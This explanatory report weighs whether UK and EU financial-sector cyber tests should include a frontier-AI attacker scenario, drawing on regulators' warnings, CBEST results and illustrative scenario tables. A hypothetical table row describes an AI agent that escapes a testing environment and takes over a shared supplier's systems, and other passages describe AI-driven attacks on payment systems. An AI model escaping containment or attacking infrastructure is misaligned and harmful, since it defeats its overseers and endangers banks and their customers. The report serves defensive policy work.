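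CORST is separate from the Bank's work on how AI might affect markets. The Bank uses a system-wide exploratory scenario to study shocks that spread through markets. AI turmoil is one option for the next exercise, but the Bank had not decided by October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The current exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies as part of a deep recession.

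The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which uses simulated markets to study AI agents as portfolio managers (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). One worry is that many agents could react to the same news by selling the same assets, even if each was doing what its owner wanted. None of this work includes a cyber-attack on a bank, so it cannot show how firms would cope with an AI attacker.

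### What the 2027 scenario leaves open

The Bank of England has announced a frontier-AI scenario but has not made clear whether the AI is the attacker or only the cause of an outage, how fast it acts, or how many firms it hits. The best clues are three outlooks the Bank set out in July 2026 for how AI and cyber defences might develop. These are not test scenarios, and the designers of CORST may choose something else.

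In the most favourable outlook, major firms and suppliers fix weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them at scale. The risk then comes largely from the repairs, because constant, hurried patching can cause outages. Firms may also come to rely on a handful of AI companies to find and fix flaws.

The middle outlook assumes that AI still cannot carry out reliable, fully autonomous attacks at scale on well-defended targets. Large firms adapt, but disruption reaches them through smaller suppliers, shared software or other sectors such as telecoms. For example, a supplier might shut down a shared service as a precaution, cutting off several banks that had not been attacked.

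In the worst outlook, attackers get much better AI before firms have adapted. They could exploit the same weakness at several firms, and suppliers might be unable to help all their clients at once. Disruption could then spread through payments, trading, clearing and settlement.

AI could therefore play several quite different parts in a CORST scenario. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Part played by AI | What might happen | What would be different for firms |
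|---|---|---|
| Attacker with a human-set goal | An agent uses one software flaw to enter several payment firms and alter their records | The agent may still be inside, changing its approach, while staff restore the data |
| Attacker with no malicious human behind it | An agent escapes from a testing environment and takes over a shared supplier's systems | Firms may not know what the agent is trying to do or when it will stop |
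| Source of newly found flaws | Banks rush out the same urgent patch, and it crashes their payment platforms | Firms can look for a technical fix without having to remove an intruder |
| Failed supplier | An AI service that banks use to find and repair flaws goes offline | Repairs slow down while the backlog grows |

The Bank could call any of these a frontier-AI scenario, but only the first two include an autonomous AI attacker. A test built on a faulty patch could still be valuable, but it wouldn't test how firms behave when an opponent reacts to what they do.

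The speed of an attack would matter even if the final damage stayed the same. If three banks lose their payment platforms over three weeks, the second and third can learn from the first and perhaps close the flaw in time, but they get no warning if all three go down in one morning. In July the Bank said its AI testing would probably need to consider whether existing tools and coordination still work when firms have less time to identify, contain and recover from an incident.

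The number of firms affected matters partly because firms share alternative payment routes. In the 2022 scenario, the attacker altered data at two firms, so other banks could still help. If twenty firms were affected, the alternative routes might be overloaded or out of action too. The Bank has asked whether some critical systems need stronger recovery options, such as rebuilding them from scratch in an isolated environment or keeping a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service. A scenario that hit many firms would be a good way to test whether those options are worth their cost.

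The designers also have to decide how capable the AI should be. The Bank reported in July that open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, may trail the best closed models by only four to eight months. CORST26 will take more than a year from launch to published findings. If the 2027 test takes about as long, a model restricted to trusted users when the test begins could have a freely available equivalent well before firms read the results. A scenario limited to what criminals can do when the test begins might therefore be out of date by the time firms act on the results.

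An AI attacker would be most distinctive in CORST if it could respond to the participants. The organisers could simulate this without real AI. For example, if firms announced in a workshop that they were switching to a backup supplier, the organisers could have the attacker target that supplier an hour later. If the failures followed a fixed sequence instead, firms would be rehearsing a severe outage and could use the same recovery plan for a flood.

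## The case for a separate AI-attacker scenario

People who favour a separate scenario want firms to practise against an AI attacker before a real one reaches a bank. No official body has made their whole case, but several made parts of it during 2026. Put together, the argument is:

1. Frontier AI makes cyber-attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous.
2. Scenarios drawn from past attacks take too long to catch up with a change this rapid.
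3. Cheaper attacks and shared software make it more likely that attackers will hit several firms at once.
4. Firms and authorities cannot improvise a response to that, so they should rehearse it before it happens.

Official bodies have been most emphatic about how AI changes attacks. But they mostly ask firms to prepare better, which firms could do without a new scenario.

### Faster and cheaper attacks

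In a joint statement in May 2026, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury said they expected the risks to grow as more advanced models became available. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU financial system as a whole, used stronger language in a formal warning dated 25 June. It described models that can find software flaws, write code to exploit them and carry out full-scale attacks autonomously as a "paradigm shift", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). The board also raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe", as it announced in *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

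The board gave its reasons in a July report, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). One is that firms may have less time to fix software. A researcher who finds a serious flaw usually tells the software maker privately, and often allows it 90 days to prepare a patch. Once the flaw is public, criminals have traditionally needed more time to write code that exploits it and adapt that code to a particular target. The board wrote that frontier models can reportedly compress all this into much less than a day. The patch itself can help attackers, because it shows which part of the software was weak.

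Suppose a bank spends a week testing each patch on a copy of its payment platform before installing it. If criminals need three weeks to exploit the flaw, the bank has two weeks to spare. If they need one day, the bank is exposed for six days, unless it cuts the testing short and risks breaking the platform. The bank may also have far more patches to test. The Bank of England noted in July that Mozilla had fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate.

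AI also reduces the expertise, time and resources that a sophisticated attack requires, as Yong argued in September. The European Systemic Risk Board concluded that financial firms must now take seriously some attackers they could previously have ignored. This is a problem for CBEST, because only the highest-scoring attackers get a scenario. A gang that has only defrauded online shoppers would score low on its record, but with a capable AI agent it might manage an intrusion that its record would not suggest.

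The board worded these claims more strongly than its evidence supported, and it acknowledged that it had limited data on real-world use. It used "fully automated" to mean that people could build AI agents into an attack process that then runs without human intervention, not that the AI was autonomous at every stage. It also expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run.

The official warnings are also not independent of one another. Andrew Bailey leads both the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board. The Bank's July report and the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) both refer to changes in the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk. The Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board also relied on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Warnings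 that rest partly on the same tests are weaker evidence than the same number of separate investigations would be.

### Why scenarios based on past attacks arrive late

Before a threat intelligence provider can base a scenario on a documented AI attack, a victim has to notice the attack, work out what happened and tell others. The test then takes more time.

Suppose criminals first use an autonomous agent to break into a bank in January 2027, and investigators publish a reliable account in July. Another UK bank begins a CBEST project that month and includes the new attacker. These projects usually take 9 to 12 months, so the bank would finish between April and July 2028, 15 to 18 months after the first attack. The bank may still have most of the repairs to do. An EU bank that had just finished a live test when the account appeared might wait much longer to test against the new attacker. By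 then, the attackers would probably be using better models.

Such a delay does little harm when attackers' methods change slowly. A ransomware scenario based on 2025 incidents could still be a fair test in 2027. The argument from lag therefore holds only if AI attackers improve quickly compared with the time it takes to document and test an attack.

The Bank of England gave some support to that view in July. It told firms not to treat frontier AI as "a minor extension of the existing cyber threat" or assume that the risk would stay the same. It accepted that models still lacked some of the abilities needed for reliable, covert attacks on well-defended targets. But those abilities are closely related to others that had improved greatly in a short time, such as recovering from errors and completing long sequences of tasks. The gap could therefore close quickly, leaving firms less time to adapt.

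In one of three fictional stories in the European Systemic Risk Board's report, a hostile state obtains a powerful AI model. Intelligence services learn of this but wrongly conclude that the state will use the model mainly against military, energy and water targets. The state instead attacks the EU's payment, clearing and settlement systems, then leaks the model so that criminals can join in. A bank that waited for good intelligence about AI attacks on finance would not have received any. The board attached no probability to the story, so it shows only that such an intelligence failure is conceivable.

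In one of the other two stories, criminals rob smaller banks and crypto firms. In the other, foreign spies gain hidden access to large banks and financial authorities within three months. The spies cause almost no disruption, so payments continue and no bank exceeds an impact tolerance. A stress test that measures disruption would barely detect them, whereas a live test could show whether a bank's security team would notice. "An AI-attacker scenario" could mean any of these three attacks, and the right exercise depends on which one the authorities have in mind. People with clear motives are behind all three, so none helps a regulator write a scenario about an AI system that attacks with no malicious human involved.

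Authorities could shorten the delay without inventing a scenario. In July 2026 the Bank of England set up a forum where financial firms with access to advanced models exchange information with regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Business Quarter. If a bank reported an AI intrusion there within days, other firms' providers might be able to use the evidence months before a public account appeared. But the forum would not help the first victim, whom supporters of a separate scenario also worry about.

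The argument from lag also gives no basis for choosing which new scenario to write. Firms might spend 2027 rehearsing against agents that hunt for software flaws, while real criminals use AI mainly to imitate executives on the phone. A scenario based on a past attack is late, but it reflects something attackers have actually done. The case for looking ahead is strongest where the scenario depends on features that many kinds of AI attack would share, such as less time to respond.

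### Attacks on several firms at once

Cyber-attacks on finance have mostly harmed one institution at a time, and the European Systemic Risk Board argued that financial stability relies on this pattern. Attacks rarely succeed, they seldom overlap, and advanced, coordinated ones require a lot of money and time. Cheap automated attacks would weaken all three protections.

If a small team of hackers found a flaw in a remote-access program used by twelve banks, it might have the staff to pursue only two of the banks. With AI agents, it could pursue all twelve and decide later which to rob. The Bank of England pointed out that attackers need only one overlooked weakness, while defenders have to find and fix many, including those in their suppliers' systems.

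The harm from an attack depends on which institutions it disrupts as well as how many. The financial system can probably absorb all twelve banks losing their office email for a day, but if one clearing house stops, the banks that depend on it may have no alternative. The European Systemic Risk Board considered market infrastructures especially vulnerable for this reason.

In his August letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, Bailey said that dependence on "highly concentrated third-party service providers" made a system-wide disruption more dangerous, as Martin reported. That is a reason to put an AI scenario in a sector-wide stress test such as CORST.

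The scenario may not have to be about AI. Martin also describes the worst case in the UK government's 2026 National Risk Register, in which a sophisticated attack overwrites data on the hard drives of financial infrastructure. Recovery could take years, and people who no longer trusted their account balances might rush to withdraw money. Firms could rehearse for that without deciding whether an AI system was responsible. But AI may change how likely such an attack is and how many firms it reaches before anyone understands it.

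### Rehearsal, and what officials have asked for

Finally, some responses take too long to learn during an attack. Bailey's letter stressed the ability to restore critical systems from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on empty machines. To do this, a bank needs trustworthy copies of its software and data, spare equipment, and staff who know what to restore first. If any of these is missing, it is much better for the bank to find out in a workshop than during an attack.

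Supporters can add that a rehearsal is worthwhile even if AI attackers prove less capable than they fear. A bank that can rebuild its payment platform after an AI attack can probably rebuild it after a fire. But this also weakens the case for a separate scenario, since the bank could practise the same recovery in a fire scenario.

Officials' requests vary widely. The May joint statement created no new regulatory requirements, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) explains that the authorities still considered it essential that firms could deal with faster and more disruptive AI-driven attacks. A firm could work towards that by running its present scenarios faster. The European Systemic Risk Board addressed its warning, summarised in A&O Shearman's *ESRB issues warning on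 systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models* (2026), to a wider audience. The Financial Stability Board (2026) described Bailey's priorities for governments as well as firms.

| Statement in 2026 | What its authors wanted | Did they want an AI-attacker scenario? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement by the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury, May | Firms should improve governance, fix flaws faster, manage suppliers, protect systems and recover quickly | They did not ask for one |
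| European Systemic Risk Board's warning, June | Firms and others should strengthen their cyber defences; authorities should reflect the risks in supervision and oversight | Not specifically, though supervision can include testing |
| European Systemic Risk Board's report, July | Authorities, firms, AI developers and software suppliers should act together; authorities would have to adapt their stress tests | They expected changes to stress tests but did not propose a test scenario |
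| Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*, July | Firms should act on the joint statement; the Bank was working to put AI scenarios into cyber and operational tests | Yes to AI scenarios, but they did not specify an autonomous attacker |
| Bailey's letter to the G20, August | Governments should support the safe release of AI models; firms and technology providers should prepare for "more severe scenarios" and simultaneous disruption | They could meet this request with a severe scenario that had another cause |

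Only the Bank of England's July report commits an authority to including AI scenarios in cyber tests. The Bank was adding AI to the existing approach, and it still wanted firms to base their resilience work on severe but plausible scenarios.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee had earlier called for AI-specific stress tests in its 2026 report on AI in financial services, and accused the authorities of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected that description in a letter published in April, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, replied that the Bank was already using scenario analysis and simulations.

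Much of that work concerned AI agents that trade in markets, but in July the Bank of England wrote that its reply to the committee had also covered AI scenarios in cyber and operational testing. The committee's demand therefore supports the case for testing AI risks in general, and only part of the Bank's reply concerns AI attackers.

The Bank had been working on AI scenarios, and by November it had announced one for 2027. It has not made such scenarios a new requirement for firms. Business Quarter reported that joint guidance on cyber risk from the Bank, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA, open for consultation until 26 February 2027, would clarify existing requirements without adding any.

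### What firms expect

Most firms seem to share the authorities' concern. According to Business Quarter, 88% of firms responding to research by the Bank of England and the FCA expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risk profiles over the next two years. The figure appears to come from the two authorities' fourth AI survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026).

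The exercise would probably produce little if most participants in CORST regarded the AI attacker as science fiction. The survey makes that reaction seem less likely, and it suggests that security staff who ask for money to prepare may be taken seriously.

The survey can't show that the firms are right. Their managers read the official warnings too, so their answers don't independently confirm those warnings. The 88% also combines firms that expected a moderate impact with firms that expected a high one. A firm worried about rushed patches or a supplier's outage could have given the same answer as a firm that feared an autonomous intruder.

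Before developers announced the latest models, 82% of respondents to the Bank's systemic risk survey for the first half of 2026 already named a cyber-attack among their top five risks to the UK financial system, and 26% considered cyber risk the biggest. These figures cannot be compared directly with the later one, because the question was different. Firms that expect AI to affect their risks may still think their current scenarios are good enough.

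### Whether the scenario would soon be out of date

A scenario based on a particular AI system could quickly become outdated. Models released at the end of 2025 completed about a third of one simulated network attack on average, and by the following spring the best new models could finish it. A scenario based on the best model available that winter would have described a much weaker attacker than firms faced a few months later.

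Test designers can avoid part of this problem by describing what the attacker can do without naming a model. The European Systemic Risk Board took a similar approach, using Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples but writing that its conclusions applied to frontier models in general. A test could specify an attacker that exploits a newly published flaw within six hours, attacks ten firms at once and tries another route when blocked. For the next test, the designers could cut the time to two hours and raise the number of firms to thirty.

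Regular revision suits CORST because the Bank already writes a new scenario for each test. It works less well for live tests in the EU, because the gap between them is long, unless firms arrange their own exercises in between.

Revisions to the scenario should also be able to weaken the attacker. If defenders eventually gain more from AI than attackers do, as the European Systemic Risk Board expects, a scenario that keeps getting harsher could lead banks to spend money on a danger that has receded. If the whole scenario changes with each test, nobody can tell whether firms have improved. The designers could update the attacker but keep one task the same, such as rebuilding the payment platform from clean copies, then compare across tests how long firms expect that task to take.

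## The case for keeping scenarios tied to attacks already seen

Regulators could instead keep basing scenarios on attacks that real criminals, spies or insiders have carried out. No bank or trade body appears to have publicly opposed an AI-attacker scenario. The case against one comes mostly from the frameworks' own rules, and from officials and industry groups who accept parts of the argument but don't conclude that tests should exclude AI attackers.

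The sector's early public response to the new models was calm. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group discussed them in April 2026, and its co-chairs, the Bank of England and UK Finance, then said the industry "is prepared for these developments". They reported general agreement that firms should keep focusing on "effective practices", according to Insurance Journal (2026). Both co-chairs had reasons to sound reassuring, and the Bank's warnings were much stronger by July.

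### Findings that a board will act on

A CBEST test ends with a report that includes a summary for the firm's board, followed by a repair plan that supervisors track for 6 to 12 months or longer. The Bank of England expects the evidence behind the scenarios to support the request for repair funding. Applying this argument to AI attackers is an inference from the rules.

Suppose a bank's head of security asks the board for £5 million to separate the payment platform from the office network after a test. If the testers copied a gang that robbed two other banks by getting from one system into the other, the directors can ask what happened to those banks. If the testers instead imitated an AI agent that nobody has yet encountered, a director may reasonably ask why the bank should prepare for this imaginary attacker rather than another.

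The FCA came close to this view after asking firms how they were using and preparing for frontier AI. It suggested that firms may need to distinguish observed risks and evidence about their own systems from "more speculative scenarios" to keep their response proportionate.

Tying scenarios to attacks already seen also limits how extreme they can become. The Investment Association, a trade body for UK fund managers, convened 14 member firms to define "severe but plausible" and published their conclusions in 2024. Some members feared that constant pressure to stretch scenarios would make them disproportionately severe. Scenarios with AI attackers are easy to stretch because a designer can always add more copies of the agent or make each one faster.

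Commercial incentives are another reason for caution. The Bank of England's *Understanding cyber threat intelligence operations*, a companion to the CBEST guide, calls commercial threat intelligence "the subject of much vendor hype". Without an evidence requirement, a provider could win business by describing the most frightening attacker.

Waiting for documented attacks has an obvious drawback, which supporters of a separate scenario point out: it causes delay. Careful reasoning about threats doesn't have to stop at documented attacks. *A threat‐intelligence driven methodology to incorporate uncertainty in cyber risk* (Dekker, 2023) proposes a method that covers possible or plausible techniques as well as probable ones. The Investment Association's group likewise concluded that an unlikely scenario can still be plausible. In 2019 the FCA suggested that firms' own scenarios could take account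 of "horizon risks", including technological developments. CBEST is therefore stricter than the rules for firms' own tests.

The evidence also depends on what firms look for. In the 2025 CBEST tests, most firms rated day-to-day gathering and analysis of threat intelligence as their strongest area, while planning what they needed to know scored lowest. A bank could process reports about known gangs efficiently without anyone looking for signs of AI agents.

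A test with a speculative attacker can still find real weaknesses. If an imitation AI agent enters through a server that the bank forgot to patch, the board knows that the way in exists, even if it doubts that such an attacker will come soon. This is a reason to label speculative scenarios clearly and limit their share of the test rather than ban them.

### Why the attacker's identity might not matter

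UK resilience rules are mainly about losing a service, whoever or whatever caused the loss, which is why the Prudential Regulation Authority's impact tolerances take a disruption for granted. The FCA suggested in 2019 that firms begin by assuming that key resources are unavailable, "the cause not being material". It later listed five scenarios for firms to consider:

- corrupted, deleted or manipulated data;
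- unavailable buildings or key staff;
- unavailable outside suppliers;
- disruption at other firms in the market;
- lost or reduced technology.

An AI attack on payments would cause one or more of the following: corrupted payment records, the loss of a bank's cloud supplier, or trouble at other banks. A bank that has already rehearsed these has practised much of what it would need to do. In guidance that does not discuss AI attackers, the Investment Association states that root causes matter less than the effect on important business services.

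According to the same guidance, specifying the cause can still improve the firm's response. If illness keeps a fund manager's investment team at home, the firm should ask which other teams might catch it. After an intrusion, a bank should ask which other systems the intruder has reached. The Investment Association's group decided that cyber scenarios needed extra care because attackers intend harm, the disruption can last longer, and the backups may not be reliable. Unlike a flood, an attacker can deliberately target a bank's backups.

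This reply distinguishes attackers from accidents but not AI attackers from human ones, since a patient gang can also corrupt backups. A recovery exercise needs an AI attacker only if the AI would change what the bank loses or how long staff have to respond. Designers can already make most of those changes without mentioning AI. They can remove more resources for longer, and the Investment Association's group wanted firms to include incidents that begin suddenly.

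The argument is therefore strong for firms' own recovery tests and most sector-wide stress tests, but much weaker for live tests, which examine whether a particular kind of attacker can get in and whether anyone notices. It also does not cover quiet theft, like the spying in one of the European Systemic Risk Board's stories. The Investment Association's group did not necessarily count stolen data as an operational resilience incident, because the service may keep running.

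### Familiar methods and familiar weaknesses

Industry and government bodies make this argument most openly. UK Finance, for example, holds that the underlying risks are not new. The FCA reported that firms with good basic defences were likely to be better placed to deal with frontier AI. In May, the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury jointly recommended familiar protections, such as controlling access and securing networks, but also told firms to consider AI-enabled defences that could match the speed of AI-driven attacks. In November, the National Cyber Security Centre reported that the AI-assisted attacks it had seen were not novel. None of these bodies concluded that tests should leave AI attackers out.

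CBEST results provide the best evidence that familiar methods still work. The Bank of England (2025) counted 469 successful tactics across 13 assessments, or about 36 per test. A tactic is a step such as gaining entry, stealing a password or hiding from security software, as classified in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue contains far fewer than 469 tactics, so the total must count the same ones many times. The Bank did not publish the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown.

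Many of the techniques that worked in these tests were mundane. Testers gathered employees' names and roles from public sources, then often got in through deceptive emails or a compromised supplier. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was contacting them. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders, and some accounts had far more access than their users needed. Testers also exploited unpatched or inconsistently configured systems, and some firms had not properly encrypted their stored data.

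Poor separation between networks made it easier to reach important systems. Some firms had not properly separated their software development systems from those that serve customers. Badly tuned monitoring meant that firms could miss the early stages of an attack or data leaving their networks.

The testers most often posed as highly capable state hackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders. The most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, an insider or staff being deceived. The Bank did not break the 469 tactics down by attacker, so we can't tell from the total whether testers posing as state hackers needed anything more sophisticated than those posing as criminals did.

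In its 2025 report, the Bank lists "AI-driven automation" among the methods of highly capable attackers, alongside custom malware and the use of previously unknown software flaws. Opponents of a separate AI scenario can argue that CBEST therefore already treats AI as one more method. But the Bank was describing a class of attacker, and did not report that any of the 13 red teams used AI.

Many of the same weaknesses appear in the Bank of England's 2023 report and the Bank of England's 2024 report.

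| Weakness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with too much access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exposed passwords or other credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poorly separated networks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gaps in monitoring | Yes, mainly too little logging | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive details in job descriptions or on social media | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unpatched systems | Not named | Yes | Yes |
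| Staff deceived by phishing | Not named; some firms reported it promptly | Yes | Yes |
| Weak identity checks at helpdesks | Not named | Not named | Yes |

These reports show that regulators keep finding the same basic problems in important firms. They cover different groups of firms, and the Bank did not publish how many had each weakness, so they can't show that any one bank ignored its results or that phishing became more effective after 2023. The Bank also observed in 2023 that firms with mature security were more likely to disrupt even the most sophisticated or persistent attackers. A bank doesn't need a new scenario to discover that removing passwords from its shared folders can improve its chances against both human and AI attackers.

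This evidence is partly circular. Testers who imitate known attackers use known methods, so they mostly find the weaknesses those methods exploit. The results show that familiar attacks still succeed, but they can't rule out that an AI attacker would have other methods to try.

Basic weaknesses could also make a fast attacker more dangerous. Suppose a bank has 50,000 files in folders that every employee can open, and three of those files contain administrators' passwords. A human intruder might search for days, giving the security team several chances to notice. An AI agent might find all three within an hour, leaving the bank far less time to recover from the same weakness.

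The 2024 tests suggest that some firms would struggle to use even the time they had. After detecting the testers, some could not contain them. Some also lacked suitable communication channels for managing an incident, so an intruder already in the network could watch staff coordinate their response. In 2023 the Bank had also found incident-tracking systems that were too easy to access. An AI agent that could read staff's messages as they typed them might move to another system before anyone blocked it.

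Familiar weaknesses can also be combined in new ways. Firms told the FCA that frontier models can join several lower-rated flaws into a route through their systems. A bank that ranks each flaw separately might put all of them at the bottom of its repair list. Firms also reported that they could not respond to flaws as fast as models were finding them, so a bank advised to fix the basics may not be able to do so in time.

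These replies weaken the claim that AI attackers would change little for a firm with ordinary defects, but they mostly concern speed and how an attacker combines flaws. A red team could test some of that by moving faster within an existing criminal scenario.

### Scarce testing time

Thirteen assessments is a small number for a financial sector as large as the UK's, and each test takes most of a year. Testers who spend time on one scenario have less time for others. The Bank does not give this as a reason to exclude AI attackers, so this argument is also a reconstruction.

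A red team with 12 weeks to imitate a ransomware gang, a dishonest employee and a compromised supplier could spend four weeks on each. Adding an AI attacker would cut that to three weeks each or replace one of the three. If it replaced the employee or the supplier, the test would omit what the Bank considers a continuing risk that firms often find hard to address. If the testers used a real agent, they would also need time to set up its safety controls.

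Repairs are also a bottleneck. Several firms told the FCA that autonomous discovery brings limited benefits if they can't keep up with the volume of findings. A bank still fixing problems from its last test may gain little from a test that finds more.

When several CBEST scenarios begin with the same steps, testers can save time by performing those steps once and then branching out. Adding an AI attacker that enters through the same supplier as a criminal gang might therefore take only an extra week or two, to test the part that differs.

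An even quicker option is to use the final review, where the testers should give their opinion of what they could have achieved with more time and resources. They could also consider what an attacker with hundreds of AI agents might have done from the point the testers had reached. Their answer would be a judgement rather than a demonstration, but it would take an afternoon instead of several weeks.

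The choice is harder for the Bank of England's sector-wide stress test, because each exercise has one central scenario. The 2027 exercise will centre on frontier AI, but firms can still practise a recovery they may need anyway if the designers choose damage that other causes could also produce, such as corrupted records at several banks.

Limited testing time is a reason to run the most informative scenarios, which are not always the ones with the longest record. The CBEST results complicate the case for testing only against familiar attackers. If another phishing scenario is likely to lead testers to another spreadsheet of passwords, a bank could check its shared folders now and use the testing weeks for a scenario whose outcome it can't predict.

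## The case for changing how tests are run rather than adding a scenario

Regulators could also keep the current list of attackers and change what each one can do. Supporters treat AI as a tool that ransomware gangs, foreign spies and dishonest employees might all use, so they see little sense in confining it to one scenario. They want every scenario to assume faster, cheaper and more persistent attacks. They also want firms to test more often, because attackers' tools improve between tests.

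The ECB accepts at least the premise of this argument. Claudia Buch, who chairs its Supervisory Board, told the chief executives of the euro area's most significant banks that the new models "do not introduce entirely new risks" but greatly increase the speed and scale of existing ones (*Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026). She described a long-term shift rather than "a risk tied to any single tool". If she is right, a scenario about one kind of AI attacker would cover only part of the change.

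Some of the keenest supporters of this change sell automated testing. In *Agentic AI Pen Testing*, Jay Kaplan (2026), who runs the testing company Synack, argued that autonomous agents can widen a test's coverage and shorten its cycle. Security Arsenal, another security company, argued that a test at human speed "increasingly under-represents the threat". Ethiack's *ECB AI Cybersecurity Action Plan* presents continuous testing against AI attacks as an obligation under DORA, but the ECB's letter did not demand this, and DORA normally allows three years between live tests. These companies may be right about attackers' speed, but they would earn more if banks tested all year round.

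### One ransomware scenario, rewritten

"Faster" and "more persistent" are too vague for a test plan and need numbers. The hypothetical payments bank that added an AI attacker as its scenario-X also had an ordinary criminal scenario, in which a ransomware gang wants to lock the payment platform. Testers playing the gang send deceptive emails, steal a password, find an administrator's account and stop before encrypting anything.

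A rewritten version could keep the gang, its motive, its basic route and its flags, but change four settings. The numbers below are only illustrations.

| Setting | Ordinary version | Rewritten version | What the change tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The gang exploits a newly published flaw after three weeks and pauses for a day or two between stages | It exploits the flaw within a day and starts each new stage within an hour | Whether the bank can patch, and then contain an intruder, in time |
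| Parallel attempts | One way in at a time | Twenty at once, through email, suppliers and exposed servers | Whether analysts can pick out the real intrusion among many alarms |
| Skill | What the gang has shown in past attacks | The same, plus the ability to combine several minor flaws into one route | Whether the bank has left minor flaws unrepaired because it ranked each one separately |
| Persistence | The gang gives up after two failed weeks | It returns by another route within a day of every eviction, for all 12 weeks | Whether the bank finds every foothold, and whether its staff can keep going |

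The one-day setting has some official support. UK regulators wrote in November that advanced AI can let attackers exploit flaws within hours or days instead of weeks or months, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026).

On a fixed budget, an attacker using a more capable model can make fewer attempts. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) estimated that computing for a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Claude Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with models such as GPT-5.5, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. A gang with $10,000 could afford one or two attempts with Mythos Preview, five to ten with GPT-5.5, or 100 to 200 with one of the cheapest models. A test designer who gives the gang 200 attempts with Mythos Preview implicitly assumes a budget of $1 million to $2 million.

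An attacker whose attempts usually fail can still succeed by making many of them. If attempts were independent and each had a 2% chance of success, 100 of them would have an 87% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, though. Copies of one model may all fail at the same obstacle, and every clumsy failure gives the bank another chance to notice the attack.

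Human testers can reproduce much of this without AI. They can send crude attempts in bulk with ordinary scripts. To reproduce an AI's speed, they can find a route slowly, then repeat it quickly from a fresh account with prepared commands. If the defenders catch the slow intruder and miss the fast one, speed was probably the reason. A single fast test couldn't show that, because the bank might have missed a slow intruder too. The comparison is imperfect, since defenders who catch the first intruder will be on guard for the second.

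Changing how tests are run fits CBEST's evidence rule better than adding a new attacker, because the gang is real and the provider needs new evidence only for the settings. But a director who doubts a test with an imaginary AI agent has just as much reason to doubt one with twenty simultaneous break-ins, which nobody has seen. The approach also does little to prepare a bank for an AI system that attacks with no malicious human behind it, unless testers treat the system as a compromised supplier.

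### Testing more often

A CBEST project takes most of a year, so no firm could run one every quarter. More frequent tests would have to be smaller. The payments bank might probe its internet-facing systems with software every week, repeat one stage of the ransomware scenario every few months, and run the full live test on its usual schedule.

Banks, through the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), recently asked the ECB to delay upcoming live tests under DORA, along with on-site inspections. In its letter of 26 May, *Frontier AI* (2026), AFME argued that these compete for the specialists needed to fix the flaws that AI is finding. AFME represents firms that supervisors test, so it has an interest in lighter supervision. Still, the shortage of specialists is a real objection to testing more often.

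In July the ECB moved the deadline for its annual IT questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. It offered to consider changes to other supervisory work case by case, but did not mention live tests. AFME had asked it to communicate any relief privately to avoid undermining public confidence. The ECB may therefore have postponed some live tests without announcing it.

### What supervisors have asked firms to do

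Buch's letter of 7 July gave banks until 31 October to send the ECB an action plan covering six areas:

- protecting exposed systems, beginning with those that face the internet;
- finding and patching flaws faster and in greater numbers;
- monitoring and detection, including AI-enabled defences;
- governance, funding, training and checks on suppliers;
- layered defences and the replacement of outdated technology;
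- response, recovery, crisis management and information sharing.

The first four are short-term work, and the last two are structural. The ECB also told banks to promptly address weaknesses found in earlier supervision, including its 2024 cyber stress test.

Some of the ECB's suggestions resemble the rewritten scenario. It wrote that exercises on "high-speed, high-volume attack scenarios", destructive attacks and cloud failures could help banks check their preparedness. It also advised banks to assume that an attacker will get past their outer defences, which is a reason to start more tests from inside the network. But the ECB listed the exercises under response and recovery, and a bank could meet the suggestion by holding a tabletop discussion.

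The ECB intends to compare banks' action plans and share its conclusions with the banks. Its letter includes no date for this and no commitment to publish the conclusions. The comparison should show which banks have planned and funded repairs, but a plan is poor evidence of what a bank could withstand.

None of this changes live tests. The ECB said DORA's requirements remain valid, and its guide for the banks it supervises still requires a test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). In the *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026), the European Supervisory Authorities for banking, insurance and markets likewise suggest possible actions under existing law. Regulation Tomorrow reported that they are also working with national authorities to clarify what supervisors expect, work that could eventually extend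 to testing.

The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA published "effective practices" on AI and cyber risk on 19 November. They mainly want firms to move from periodic patching to "exposure management", according to Financial News. Firms would continuously look for any weakness an attacker could use, including software flaws and misconfigured systems, starting with external systems and working inwards. They also encourage "hot patching", which means installing repairs automatically without interrupting a service.

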